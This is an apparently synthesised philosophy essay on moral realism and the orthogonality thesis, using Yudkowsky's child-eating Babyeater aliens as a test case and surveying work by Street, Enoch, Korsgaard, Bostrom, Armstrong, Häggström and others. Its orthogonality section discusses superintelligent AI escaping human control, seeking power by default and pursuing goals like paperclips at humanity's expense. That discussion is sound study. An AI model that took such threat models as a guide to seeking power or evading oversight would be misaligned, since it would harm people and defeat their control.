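Hassan collects examples of agreement that have nothing to do with good reasons. In an experiment from the 1930s, people watched a spot of light in a dark room and described very different movements. When they answered in front of a group, their descriptions became more alike. People are also persuaded by fluent speakers, and in one study young Chinese men were readier to accept an unfair offer if an attractive woman made it. Hassan uses such cases against realists who infer moral truth from the growth of moral agreement among humans.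 The cases count equally against inferring from the Babyeaters' unanimity that they have thought the matter through.

However, human moral beliefs also formed under punishment, conformity and war, so Parfit would have to count these as distorting influences in humans too. He would also have to define a distortion without referring to the moral conclusion he expects. If growing up to want the winnowing counts as a distorting influence only because it leads to approval of the winnowing, then the claim that undistorted minds agree is true by definition and gives no information about aliens.

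Other realists need even more agreement than Parfit did. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral truths require a convergence in what fully rational creatures would *want*, and Hassan quotes him as finding evidence of this in the tendency of moral argument to produce agreement. If a fully rational Babyeater existed, there would therefore be no moral truths of the kind Smith had in mind. Bernard Williams, a critic of realism, doubted that even complete agreement would support it. He allowed that humans might one day share an ethical outlook, but thought this would not be because they had discovered how things are, as it might be in physics.

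### Whether a Babyeater could borrow the realist's explanation

In her 2006 dilemma, Street asked how natural selection could have given humans true moral beliefs if moral facts do not depend on what humans value. David Enoch, a philosopher who defends an uncompromising form of realism, answered her in a 2010 paper and in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He looks for something that would connect moral beliefs with moral facts even though neither influences the other.

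Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured ancestors whose moral beliefs helped them survive, so those beliefs tended to recommend things that promote survival, and therefore good things. The beliefs tend to match the moral facts because both are related to survival, so nobody had to detect those facts. Careful thought can then correct many of the remaining errors.

A Babyeater could use this explanation almost unchanged. It could say that its tribe's survival is at least somewhat good, and that selection favoured tribes whose members believed in the winnowing, because those tribes raised more adults and won their wars. It could then conclude that the belief tended to recommend something good. Enoch's explanation does not require selection to have favoured each individual's survival equally, so a human reader cannot reject the Babyeater's version just because the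 winnowing kills nearly all the children. Some human beliefs also helped one tribe survive by destroying another.

Enoch claims only a rough match between evolved moral beliefs and moral truths, so he can say that the Babyeaters are right about loyalty and honour and wrong about the winnowing. But each species will think the other is the one in error. Humans will reject the winnowing by appealing to the value of a child's life, and Babyeaters will reject human squeamishness by appealing to sacrifice. At least one species is badly wrong about what matters most, yet both can give the same explanation of why they are probably right.

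Enoch grants that his account still depends on some luck, since selection might have aimed at something worthless, but he thinks this is a small weakness. It looks larger once the Babyeaters are considered, because a person needs to know which of the two species was lucky. Changing the assumption does not help much. Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, which would count strongly against a practice that leaves children in pain for a month. But a Babyeater could accept this and say that the winnowing is one of the exceptions. It could also start from the assumption that eating children is good, which it would find as obvious as Skarsaune found his, and explain its own reliability that way.

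*Morality isn't objective* quotes a realist who offers a bolder explanation, which a Babyeater could not use. The realist says that evolution made humans very intelligent and that they then worked out the moral truths, as they did with logic and mathematics. On this account, selection had to produce only a general ability to reason, not any particular moral beliefs. The Babyeaters' physics shows that they have this ability, so if moral truths are open to reason in the same way, they should have found them already or be about to.

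This realist is committed to convergence of belief and so would have to say that a species like the Babyeaters would not stay as Yudkowsky describes it. That position is consistent, but the comparison with mathematics is doubtful. A species that makes mistakes in arithmetic will see its bridges fall down, but eating children causes no comparable failure that would show the Babyeaters they were wrong. *Morality isn't objective* also doubts that we can judge the plausibility of a moral claim except by how intuitive it seems, a method it considers unreliable. Babyeaters who used that method would endorse the winnowing.

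### The pleading child

Kantians have a more direct answer, since they think a parent cannot rationally disregard what the child is saying. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, gives a similar example in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A stranger is tormenting someone, and the victim asks, "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?" Korsgaard says the tormentor can carry on, but not in the same way as before, because the victim has given him a reason to stop.

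She argues that reasons are as public as the meanings of words. Just as a person who understands a language cannot hear a sentence in it as mere noise, the tormentor cannot hear the plea that way, because he hears someone. He thinks that if he were tormented, his objection would give others a reason to stop. He would object because he is *someone*, and since the victim is someone too, he cannot deny that the victim's objection counts without denying that his own does.

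The Babyeaters feel the pull of a child's pleading and regard it as what makes the act a sacrifice, so this reply is less powerful against them than it would be against a species that felt nothing when its children cried out. A Babyeater can agree with Korsgaard that the child has given it a reason to stop, then say that it has a weightier reason to go on. To condemn it, she would have to show that practical reason also determines how much weight the plea has, which is considerably harder than showing that the plea counts for something.

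A Kantian could reply that some claims should never be weighed against others. On this view, a person is not something to be used for other people's purposes, and a tribe that eats a child to prove its own loyalty is plainly using the child. A Babyeater would probably ask why it should accept this principle. Korsgaard answers that anyone who values anything must value their own capacity to choose, and must then value it in others. Many philosophers, including some who admire her, doubt the last step, since an agent might value its own choices because they are its own.

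R. M. Hare, an English philosopher influenced by Kant, proposed a test that relies less on claims about the nature of persons. Someone who makes a moral judgment must be willing to apply it to every similar situation, including those in which they are the one affected. A parent who says that parents should eat their children must therefore accept that its own parents should have eaten it, which few humans could sincerely accept.

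A Babyeater might pass Hare's test without difficulty. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined a Nazi so devoted to his ideals that he would want others to kill him if he turned out to be Jewish, and he admitted that the test could not move such a person. He called such people fanatics and thought they were rare, but among the Babyeaters, ordinary adults would be fanatics. As children, these adults ran from their own parents, but they would say they had been too young to know better.

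In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close the gap by arguing that anyone who fully grasps another person's suffering must come to want, as strongly as the sufferer does, not to suffer it in that person's position. Each Babyeater adult would then have to weigh its one wish for the winnowing against the wishes of all the children, which would presumably outweigh it because the children greatly outnumber the adults. But this conclusion depends on weighing the two sets of wishes as though they belonged to one person. Babyeaters, like Kant, do not think that morality is a matter of satisfying wishes.

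One LessWrong commenter tried to derive a morality from self-interest alone, with rules that would suit any social creature, such as helping to punish those who break agreements, forgiving them after they have been punished, and leaving alone anyone who has no power over you. The commenter thought they might be useful in dealing with Babyeaters. The Babyeaters already follow most of these rules towards other adults, though not forgiveness. But the rules give little protection to a Babyeater child, whom others want to eat and who has nothing to bargain with. If reason does protect the child, it must be through something like Korsgaard's argument, which does not depend on what the child can offer or threaten.

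### Caligula with a history

In a 1999 paper on Korsgaard's lectures, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard offered a counterexample based on the Roman emperor Caligula, who was notorious for his cruelty. Gibbard's imaginary Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, has no desires that conflict with this, and makes no mistakes about facts or logic. Gibbard could find no inconsistency in him. If there is none, consistency alone cannot require anyone to be moral, and Kantians need some other way to show that Caligula is irrational.

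Parfit had described a milder case in *Reasons and Persons*, a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought it obvious that this preference was irrational, whether or not it fitted with everything else the man wanted. The essay *Morality is objective* uses the same method. It describes someone who wants to eat a car, knowing that this will be painful and that he won't enjoy it, and someone who wants to torture himself, also without enjoying it. The essay argues that if reasons depend only on what a person cares about, neither of them is being irrational, and it calls that conclusion crazy.

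These cases are awkward for Street, who thinks that what is valuable for someone depends on that person's own attitudes. She has to say that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. In her 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she accepts this and tries to explain why it sounds so much worse than it is. Philosophers describe their eccentrics in a sentence or two, and readers fill in the rest from people they know. A real man who enjoyed torture would almost certainly also want other things, such as friendship or peace of mind, and his cruelty would get in their way. Readers rightly sense that such a man has reasons to stop, but the man they are imagining is not coherent. A truly coherent eccentric, described in full, is so unlike a human being that we should be less confident about his reasons.

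The Babyeaters are in effect an eccentric described in full detail. Summed up in one sentence, a creature that thinks it good to eat its pleading children sounds like Caligula. Yudkowsky gives the creature an evolutionary history and a culture, and readers who laughed at the idea at first end up discussing whether the aliens are noble. The history makes the winnowing no less terrible, but it makes it much easier to believe that someone could want it without being confused.

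This helps Street only if the objection to the eccentrics was that nobody could coherently want such a thing. A full history answers that objection, at least in part, but it does not show that anyone has good *reason* to want it. Historians can explain in detail why people once believed that the Sun went round the Earth, which makes them seem much less foolish but does not make the belief true. Chappell and Parfit would likewise say that a history of the Babyeaters can make their values easier to understand without showing that they have good reason to hold them.

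The charge of stipulation can also be made against Gibbard and Street, who assume that their eccentrics are coherent. Their assumption is fair because they ask only what would follow from it. Street does not claim that a coherent Caligula has ever existed. A Kantian can reply that one is impossible, just as a largest prime is, but must then prove it.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith connects the questions of moral knowledge and moral agreement. He argues against realists who think that moral truths exist outside the natural world but are as real as anything in it. These realists have to say whether moral truths influence what minds believe.

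If moral facts have no effect on the natural world, the Babyeaters are not evidence against realism, because realism then implies nothing about anyone's moral opinions. But then moral facts have not influenced human opinions either. People have moral intuitions because of their evolution and upbringing, and if those would have been the same whatever the moral truth was, there is no reason to think the intuitions match it. Carlsmith concludes that humans would be in the same position as a machine that makes paperclips. Making one's beliefs simple and consistent would not be nearly enough to find the truth, since a Babyeater can do that too.

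If moral reality influences minds, presumably through their ability to reason, people have some hope of knowing about it. Carlsmith thinks most realists talk as though this were so, even those who officially deny it. They speak of recognising reasons, treat their intuitions as data, and become less sure of themselves when other thoughtful people disagree. But the Babyeaters can reason too, so moral reality should also influence them. We should then expect sufficiently intelligent aliens to agree with us about morality, just as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. A realist who says this is making a prediction that real aliens could falsify.

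Enoch would object that his explanation allows for moral knowledge even if moral facts do not influence minds. But a Babyeater could apparently use the same explanation, so it does not seem to give humans much more than Carlsmith allows them. Realists who think moral facts are part of the natural world have an easier reply, because natural facts influence minds all the time. They still have to explain why humans and Babyeaters would use their moral words for the same natural facts.

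Many realists take a middle position, saying that the aliens will learn what is good by reasoning but will not come to care about it. The Babyeaters would then know that the winnowing is wrong and continue it anyway. Carlsmith observes that this requires a finely adjusted influence, strong enough to correct a mind's beliefs but too weak to change its motives. The position is also hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's own view of what a well-informed alien would know and do. The realist adds that the alien would be learning about something beyond nature, but this would not change what the alien does.

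Carlsmith does find realism appealing. His deepest experiences of morality seem to him more like perceiving something than inventing it or looking inside himself, and he thinks realists do more justice to this than their opponents usually do. But a Babyeater overcoming its love for a child would presumably describe the experience in much the same way.

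## What the story shows about the orthogonality thesis, 2012 to 2026

A species that eats its children is equally dangerous to them whether or not its morality is mistaken. People who worry about artificial intelligence therefore care less about whether a mind's goals are mistaken than about whether a very intelligent mind could have them. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent mind could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), three years after Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide*.

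### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's defence

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals, his term for terminal values, along the other. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

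Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend than it first sounds. Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom can agree, because a man with that quirk could still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and obey, the thesis could still be true if an agent could plan superbly without the faculty that grasps such facts, or if it had other desires strong enough to override them. A Babyeater that is moved by its child's pleading but eats the child anyway has such an overriding desire.

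Bostrom expects evolved aliens to be much less strange than machines could be. An alien would probably care about food, injury, disease, predators and protecting its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. A machine need not have any of these motives. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

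The Babyeaters fit almost every item in Bostrom's description of a social alien. Their goals are fairly close to human ones compared with the whole range of possible goals.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, published a longer defence of the thesis in 2013. In a draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that avoids these two problems.

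Armstrong's first argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that will pursue whatever goal it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent like it designing a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goals, this designer would fail, a determined human society would fail even with a million years to try, any alien society would fail too, and no evolutionary pressures could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

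The arguments for the orthogonality thesis are strong, but an opponent could still make a weaker claim, that an agent with a monstrous goal might exist but would not last, because any small drift in its values would move it further towards the right ones. The Babyeaters would be a counterexample if they were real, since they have kept the winnowing through a scientific revolution and centuries of peace.

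Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. Human beings have included saints, serial killers and people who ate parts of themselves, and a machine that copied a human mind could have any of their goals. People also pursue goals they would never have chosen, such as filling in forms or bombing villages, when they are threatened with a gun or paid a salary, and they work at them just as hard and as cleverly. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in a single machine, which would then pursue any goal the gunman part could check. He adds that a victim at all like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own. The Xenopsychologist tells nearly the same story about the Babyeaters, whose ancestors ate their children under threat of punishment and who now consider the practice holy.

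Finally, Armstrong argues against expecting all machines far more capable than people to end up with the same few goals, a view someone could hold while accepting everything so far. He says this would have to happen even when designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. He also asks why goals that differ from what designers intended should all be alike. To make the expectation sound odd, he repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

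### Possible, easy and likely

The weak form of the thesis is that strange minds are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article edited by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes this from a strong form, which holds that an agent with a strange goal need not be more complicated or less efficient than other agents, except to the extent that the goal itself is difficult.

The article illustrates this with aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips without special difficulty, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do the same. If that mind had to be a little dim or self-deceived to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, the weak form could be true and the strong form false.

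Neither form is a claim about which minds are likely to arise. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is describing what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine any particular goal might not be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend only the possibility and then proceed as if they had shown something stronger, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

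The weak form has a more modest use in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which combines it with the idea that power is useful for most goals. If intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, and most goals would give a system a reason to seek power, then its makers should not be extremely confident beforehand that it won't. This is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how likely the system is to seek power.

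Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book with that title should be full of evidence for its claim, but isn't. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they begin by saying that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. But they are right that it takes more support to predict that something will happen than to argue that it could.

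### What a real Babyeater would add

A real species of Babyeaters would be an example of high intelligence combined with an abhorrent goal. The weak form of the thesis doesn't depend on such an example, because Armstrong's arguments from AIXI and from the variety of human goals work without it, as does Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds. One species would also be only one point on Bostrom's graph, and not a very remote one.

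The discovery would be even weaker evidence about the strong form, because nobody could tell from a single species whether its values had made it less capable. An opponent of the strong form could find some support in the story, since the Babyeaters rationalise more than humans do and have worse technology. A reader commenting on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* thought the poor technology made no sense in a species that had farmed so early, valued science so highly and gone so long without a destructive war. Yudkowsky presumably didn't mean that eating children had held them back, but another author could write the story that way.

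The Babyeaters' values came from a shared pen and from wars between tribes, neither of which AI developers use. Even a galaxy full of Babyeaters would therefore be very weak evidence about what values a company's next AI system will have.

If every species humans met turned out to share their morality, that would not refute the thesis either. The thesis is about every mind that could exist, whereas these species would all have evolved, and presumably they would all have lived in groups, raised young and dealt with cheats. They could share a morality that other possible minds lack, just as every animal capable of powered flight has wings but an airship does not.

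The agreement's implications for machines would depend on its cause. If similar selection pressures had produced it, there would be no reason to expect it from a machine that never went through them. If the species had reasoned their way to it, a machine that reasoned well might do the same. One way to tell would be to look at questions on which selection gives little guidance, such as how to treat creatures too weak to return a favour or take revenge. If species with very different histories agreed even about those, there would be good reason to doubt that highly intelligent machines would keep monstrous goals for long.

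### Paperclips or Babyeaters

Yudkowsky's readers were comparing evolved aliens with machines while he was still publishing the story. Carl Shulman, the Carl who had criticised the Babyeaters' evolution, later co-wrote "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence" (2010). In the comments under *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, he remarked in passing that the Babyeaters were not that bad and that he would "rather have a Babyeater world than paperclips". Yudkowsky asked whether he would still say this after reading the second part, in which the children die slowly in their parents' stomachs. Yudkowsky himself wrote, "I'd take the paperclips," as long as the machine making them wasn't running any sentient simulations.

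Neither man explained his preference at length, but the reason they differ is fairly clear. A universe of paperclips contains nothing good or bad, while a Babyeater world contains friendship, art and science, along with the winnowing. Shulman apparently thought the good things made the Babyeater world better than the paperclips, and Yudkowsky thought the suffering made it worse.

Yudkowsky's condition about simulations matters because a machine that cares only about paperclips, though it has no wish to hurt anyone, might create minds that suffer if simulating them helped it make more paperclips. It would also have to kill everyone already alive to turn the universe into paperclips, and his comparison covers only what is left afterwards.

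Richard Hollerith, another reader, replaced the paperclips with a machine that piles all the matter it can reach into enormous black holes, from which nothing interesting could ever develop. Yudkowsky said he would "take the black holes of course". Hollerith was shocked, because the black holes were the most evil goal he could imagine. He thought suffering passes, like a bad cold, but the loss of the universe's potential would be permanent. A third reader would rather have been a Babyeater than see either the paperclips or the black holes, and took the disagreement as a sign that human morality is less unified than Yudkowsky believed.

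Yudkowsky guessed that there was an 80 per cent chance that Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster, on most reasonable interpretations of that condition. Hollerith replied that pulling such numbers out of the air was absurd. Someone else asked Yudkowsky whether he would press a button that exterminated humanity if the Babyeaters' captain also preferred paperclips to a universe containing both civilisations, and he and the captain knew each other's preferences.

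An heir to the future with some human values and one terrible one may be worse than an heir with none, depending on how the terrible value affects others. The Babyeaters resemble humans enough to have children who can plead, and a world with such children in it can be worse than an empty one. Shulman's choice, unlike Yudkowsky's, fits a ranking of heirs by how much they resemble us, which would put almost any evolved alien ahead of almost any machine.

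The exchange also shows how far two people with similar values can diverge when they judge whole universes. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* examines this kind of divergence. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful mind had nearly all of our values but lacked, say, our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever, which he would consider worthless. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with that future. He asks whether, by Yudkowsky's standard, humans are paperclip machines to one another.

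In one of Carlsmith's examples, one utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible and another wants only to prevent suffering. They agree about almost everything in ordinary life, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up with each other but not with a machine, yet Carlsmith says nobody has shown that this is enough to keep their values similar. He still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

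### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as Bostrom meant it but object to its use in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. The premises of that argument are that superintelligent machines may arise and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given.

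Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it could win by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon think that a machine with such a broad view should also be able to ask whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary that writers on AI risk imagine a Go-playing machine that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than Go.

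Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine can consider that thought too, but would judge whether another goal is better by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip machine wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead would work out which choice led to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to smash the paperclip machine and destroy paperclips if it refuses to change, and promises to maintain a mountain of them if it agrees. The paperclip machine would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

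The Babyeaters are a better example for this dispute than a paperclip machine. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. The Babyeaters did this too when they gave up exterminating whole peoples. They have the general's breadth of view, yet they still practice the winnowing. The human record that Müller and Cannon cite comes from a single species, and even an invented one can show that a mind able to question its goals may still keep the terrible ones.

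Some philosophers would not call a mind intelligent unless its goals were reasonable. Arbital replies that a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. Likewise, deciding that the Babyeaters were not truly intelligent would not save any of their children from being eaten.

### How much a realist would have to show

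Häggström admits that he assumed in his reply that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was defending. A certain kind of moral realist would deny this, but Häggström points out that such a realist needs three claims to be true. There must be an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent mind must be able to discover it, and discovering it must compel that mind to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Carlsmith's dilemma, about whether moral truths influence minds, challenges the second and third claims.

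*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a moral realist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent, and its case against the thesis depends on realism. On Häggström's analysis, realism is only the first of three requirements, so the probability that all three hold must be lower unless the other two are certain. The post also offers a wager, arguing that if realism is false then nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. Even if that were right, it would be a reason not to worry about the thesis rather than a reason to think it false. Yudkowsky would also say that things can matter without realism of this kind.

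Häggström also describes a middle position, which he takes from Armstrong. In this view, a mind's goals change as it reflects until they settle at one of several possible end points, whichever is nearest to where they started. The orthogonality thesis would let them settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order allows only one end point. Humans and Babyeaters might then settle at different end points even though both had changed a good deal. The makers of an AI would have less freedom to choose its goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, and their main task would be to start it close to a good end point.

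### Minds that learn from human text

Most of these arguments predate the wide use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) still takes the thesis as a premise, and uses it to argue that even a superintelligent system may lack the wisdom to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. But in August 2026, Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to language models.

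Heylighen starts from the fact that an organism has to keep itself going or it dies. Natural selection has given it inner guides that steer it away from danger in time. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. He thinks values began as such guides. A language model has no such need and, in his view, no drive to survive or dominate. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. Because it learns from so much human writing, it absorbs human values along with knowledge.

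Even if language models tend to acquire human values, that would not refute the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent has a given goal. Agents built in other ways might not acquire those values. Arbital says explicitly that the thesis need not hold for every way of building an agent.

Heylighen has a more general argument that would threaten the thesis if it worked. He thinks a mind needs a rich set of values to tell which of the real world's endless possibilities are relevant, so a machine that cared only about paperclips could not do it. By Arbital's reasoning, such a machine could treat knowledge, safety and even curiosity as means to paperclips, and so could decide what was relevant as well as anyone. But even if Heylighen is right about the machine, his argument does not rule out the Babyeaters, because their values evolved together with their intelligence.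 He mentions parents' duty to care for their children as a value that people commonly treat as absolute. Babyeaters grow up with a different absolute value, which could guide their attention just as well.

Language models, unlike separately evolved aliens, can get human values directly from us. If the Babyeaters had shared those values, similar pressures or similar reasoning would have had to produce them twice. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model is a looser copy, since it learns from what people have written and not from how their brains work. It might also learn what people value without coming to value the same things.

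Like language models, the Babyeaters learned about human values from text, before they wrote their hymn. But they already had their own values when they began to read, whereas a language model gets whatever values it has from training on human text. Heylighen does not think this makes the models safe, and he concludes that developers still have to make sure the models apply those values intelligently.

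## Evidence on whether evolved species would share a morality, 2016 to 2026

Nobody has met another intelligent species, so all the evidence on whether evolved minds would agree about morality comes from Earth, and most of it from humans. If human societies that live in very different ways all approve of the same conduct, the cause must be more general than local custom, and it might operate in other species too.

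### Seven rules in sixty societies

Oliver Scott Curry, who studies the evolution of morality at Oxford, thinks morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. He takes the problems from game theory, which analyses situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. In many of these situations, everyone can gain. Two people who want the same piece of land, for example, can avoid a damaging fight if whoever arrived second gives way. Curry's theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

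Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, using anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from every inhabited region. They went through 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether people treated each behaviour as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that others did not intimidate him.

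In a later study, *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to analyse 9,653 paragraphs about ethics, covering 256 societies. They listed words for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted how often these words appeared. They used the counts to estimate how many societies held each value.

| Value | Found by human readers in 60 societies | Estimated from word counts in 256 societies |
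|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word lists also included generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 84% |
| Fair division | 15% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 78% |

The anthropologists were not looking for these seven values and often did not mention them, so the low figures do not mean that the remaining societies disapprove.

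Both methods have weaknesses. The human readers counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made favourable results more likely, although they would also have recorded any condemnation. The word counts cannot distinguish praise from condemnation, and they produce many false positives. In the paragraphs the human readers had already read, they had found family values 138 times. The computer reported them 579 times and was right in only 110 of those cases. The second project therefore adds less to the first than the number of societies suggests.

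Neither project measured how people rank the seven values. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differ in whether they put family or group first. They also expect people to condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves cooperate to rob a bank. On this theory, a species could approve of all seven behaviours and still eat its children. The Babyeaters would fit it quite well, since they are loyal and honourable, and a parent who hides its child from the winnowing is helping a relative at the tribe's expense.

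In a comment on the 60-society study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban compared human moral judgments with the behaviour of burying beetles, which help their families efficiently by killing some of their larvae. People usually think it wrong to kill one person to save five, even if all six are siblings. If Smith and Kurzban are right, the human rule against killing is not simply a way of promoting cooperation, and a species whose morality served cooperation more strictly might approve of what the beetles do.

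### One species, counted many times

Neighbouring societies copy one another and often have common ancestors, so sixty societies that agree may provide far fewer than sixty independent observations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, but acknowledge that the sample does not eliminate it.

No sample of human societies, however large or well chosen, would help answer a question about aliens, because all human societies belong to one species and share one gene pool.

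The explanation for why human societies agree may also apply to other species. Territorial disputes have the same structure among spiders as among people, and many animals settle them by display or by respecting whoever was there first. If cooperation is beneficial for the same reasons everywhere, that is a better argument for expecting aliens to share some human values than the number of human societies that agree.

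### The drift towards liberal values

Moral opinion has also changed over the centuries. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that the direction of the change is evidence for moral realism. Societies have become more liberal, by which he means more inclined to treat people as moral equals, respect their dignity and oppose needless violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval authorities executed people for gossip and for stealing cabbages. Every country has since outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

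Genetic change is too slow to explain these moral changes. Open support for racial segregation was respectable in the United States until the 1960s, but soon afterwards it would ruin a politician's career. Cultural explanations need a separate cause for each change. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but something else must have turned people against torture at about the same time, and something else again must have won women the vote. Huemer thinks it would be too much of a coincidence for separate causes to produce changes that all fit a single moral outlook. His explanation is that the outlook is correct and people are gradually discovering it.

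In his account, people come to see moral truth gradually. Most people take most of their moral beliefs from their culture, but a few are slightly less biased than the rest and notice an error. They propose a small correction, since a large one would seem absurd even to them. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Such reformers tend to be articulate and well placed, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers can start from there.

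If reason works this way in humans, it should work the same way in any species that can reason. The Babyeaters' decision to stop exterminating whole peoples for their mistakes looks like a correction of this kind, and the next might be to eat children only before they can think. However, the Babyeaters execute anyone whose dissent they blame on an inherent flaw, which would remove many of the reformers. European rulers and churches also killed reformers for centuries, which delayed the changes but did not prevent them.

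### Self-interest and empathy

Huemer's argument depends on the assumption that moral opinions would drift apart if there were no moral truths to discover. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) denies this and proposes two causes that would make societies more liberal whether or not such truths exist.

One is self-interest. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed or ruled by force, and they resist when they can. According to an account Cofnas takes from anthropologists, early humans lived much as chimpanzees do, under a dominant male. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew these males and enforced equality, at least among grown men. Hierarchy returned with farming, because militarised farming societies destroyed or absorbed their more equal neighbours. Ordinary people have been pushing back ever since, but slowly, because a king with an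 army is harder to overthrow than one strong man. If this is right, the liberal trend is partly a return to an older way of life.

The other cause is empathy. As violence becomes rarer, people find it more shocking, and they sympathise more easily with outsiders who no longer threaten them. Cofnas argues that humans evolved empathy because it was useful, so moral beliefs based on it are not evidence of any independent moral truth. This is an evolutionary debunking argument like Street's, and realists dispute it on the same grounds.

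The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell had suggested that people evolved to exclude outsiders from moral concern in dangerous conditions and include them in safe ones. Cofnas thinks this is part of the explanation, but that it can't explain how men treated women, whom they had never regarded as a dangerous foreign group. Huemer had considered a similar idea and objected that aristocrats did most of the oppressing, even though they were richer and safer than anyone else. Self-interest easily explains why aristocrats oppressed others.

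Contact between societies may also have contributed to moral convergence. According to Cofnas, Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) argues that countries that trade and share goals come to share values, and that it is partly an accident that these values are now fairly liberal. This is Galton's problem again, because if governments copied one another's reforms, the countries that abolished slavery did not each discover independently that it was wrong.

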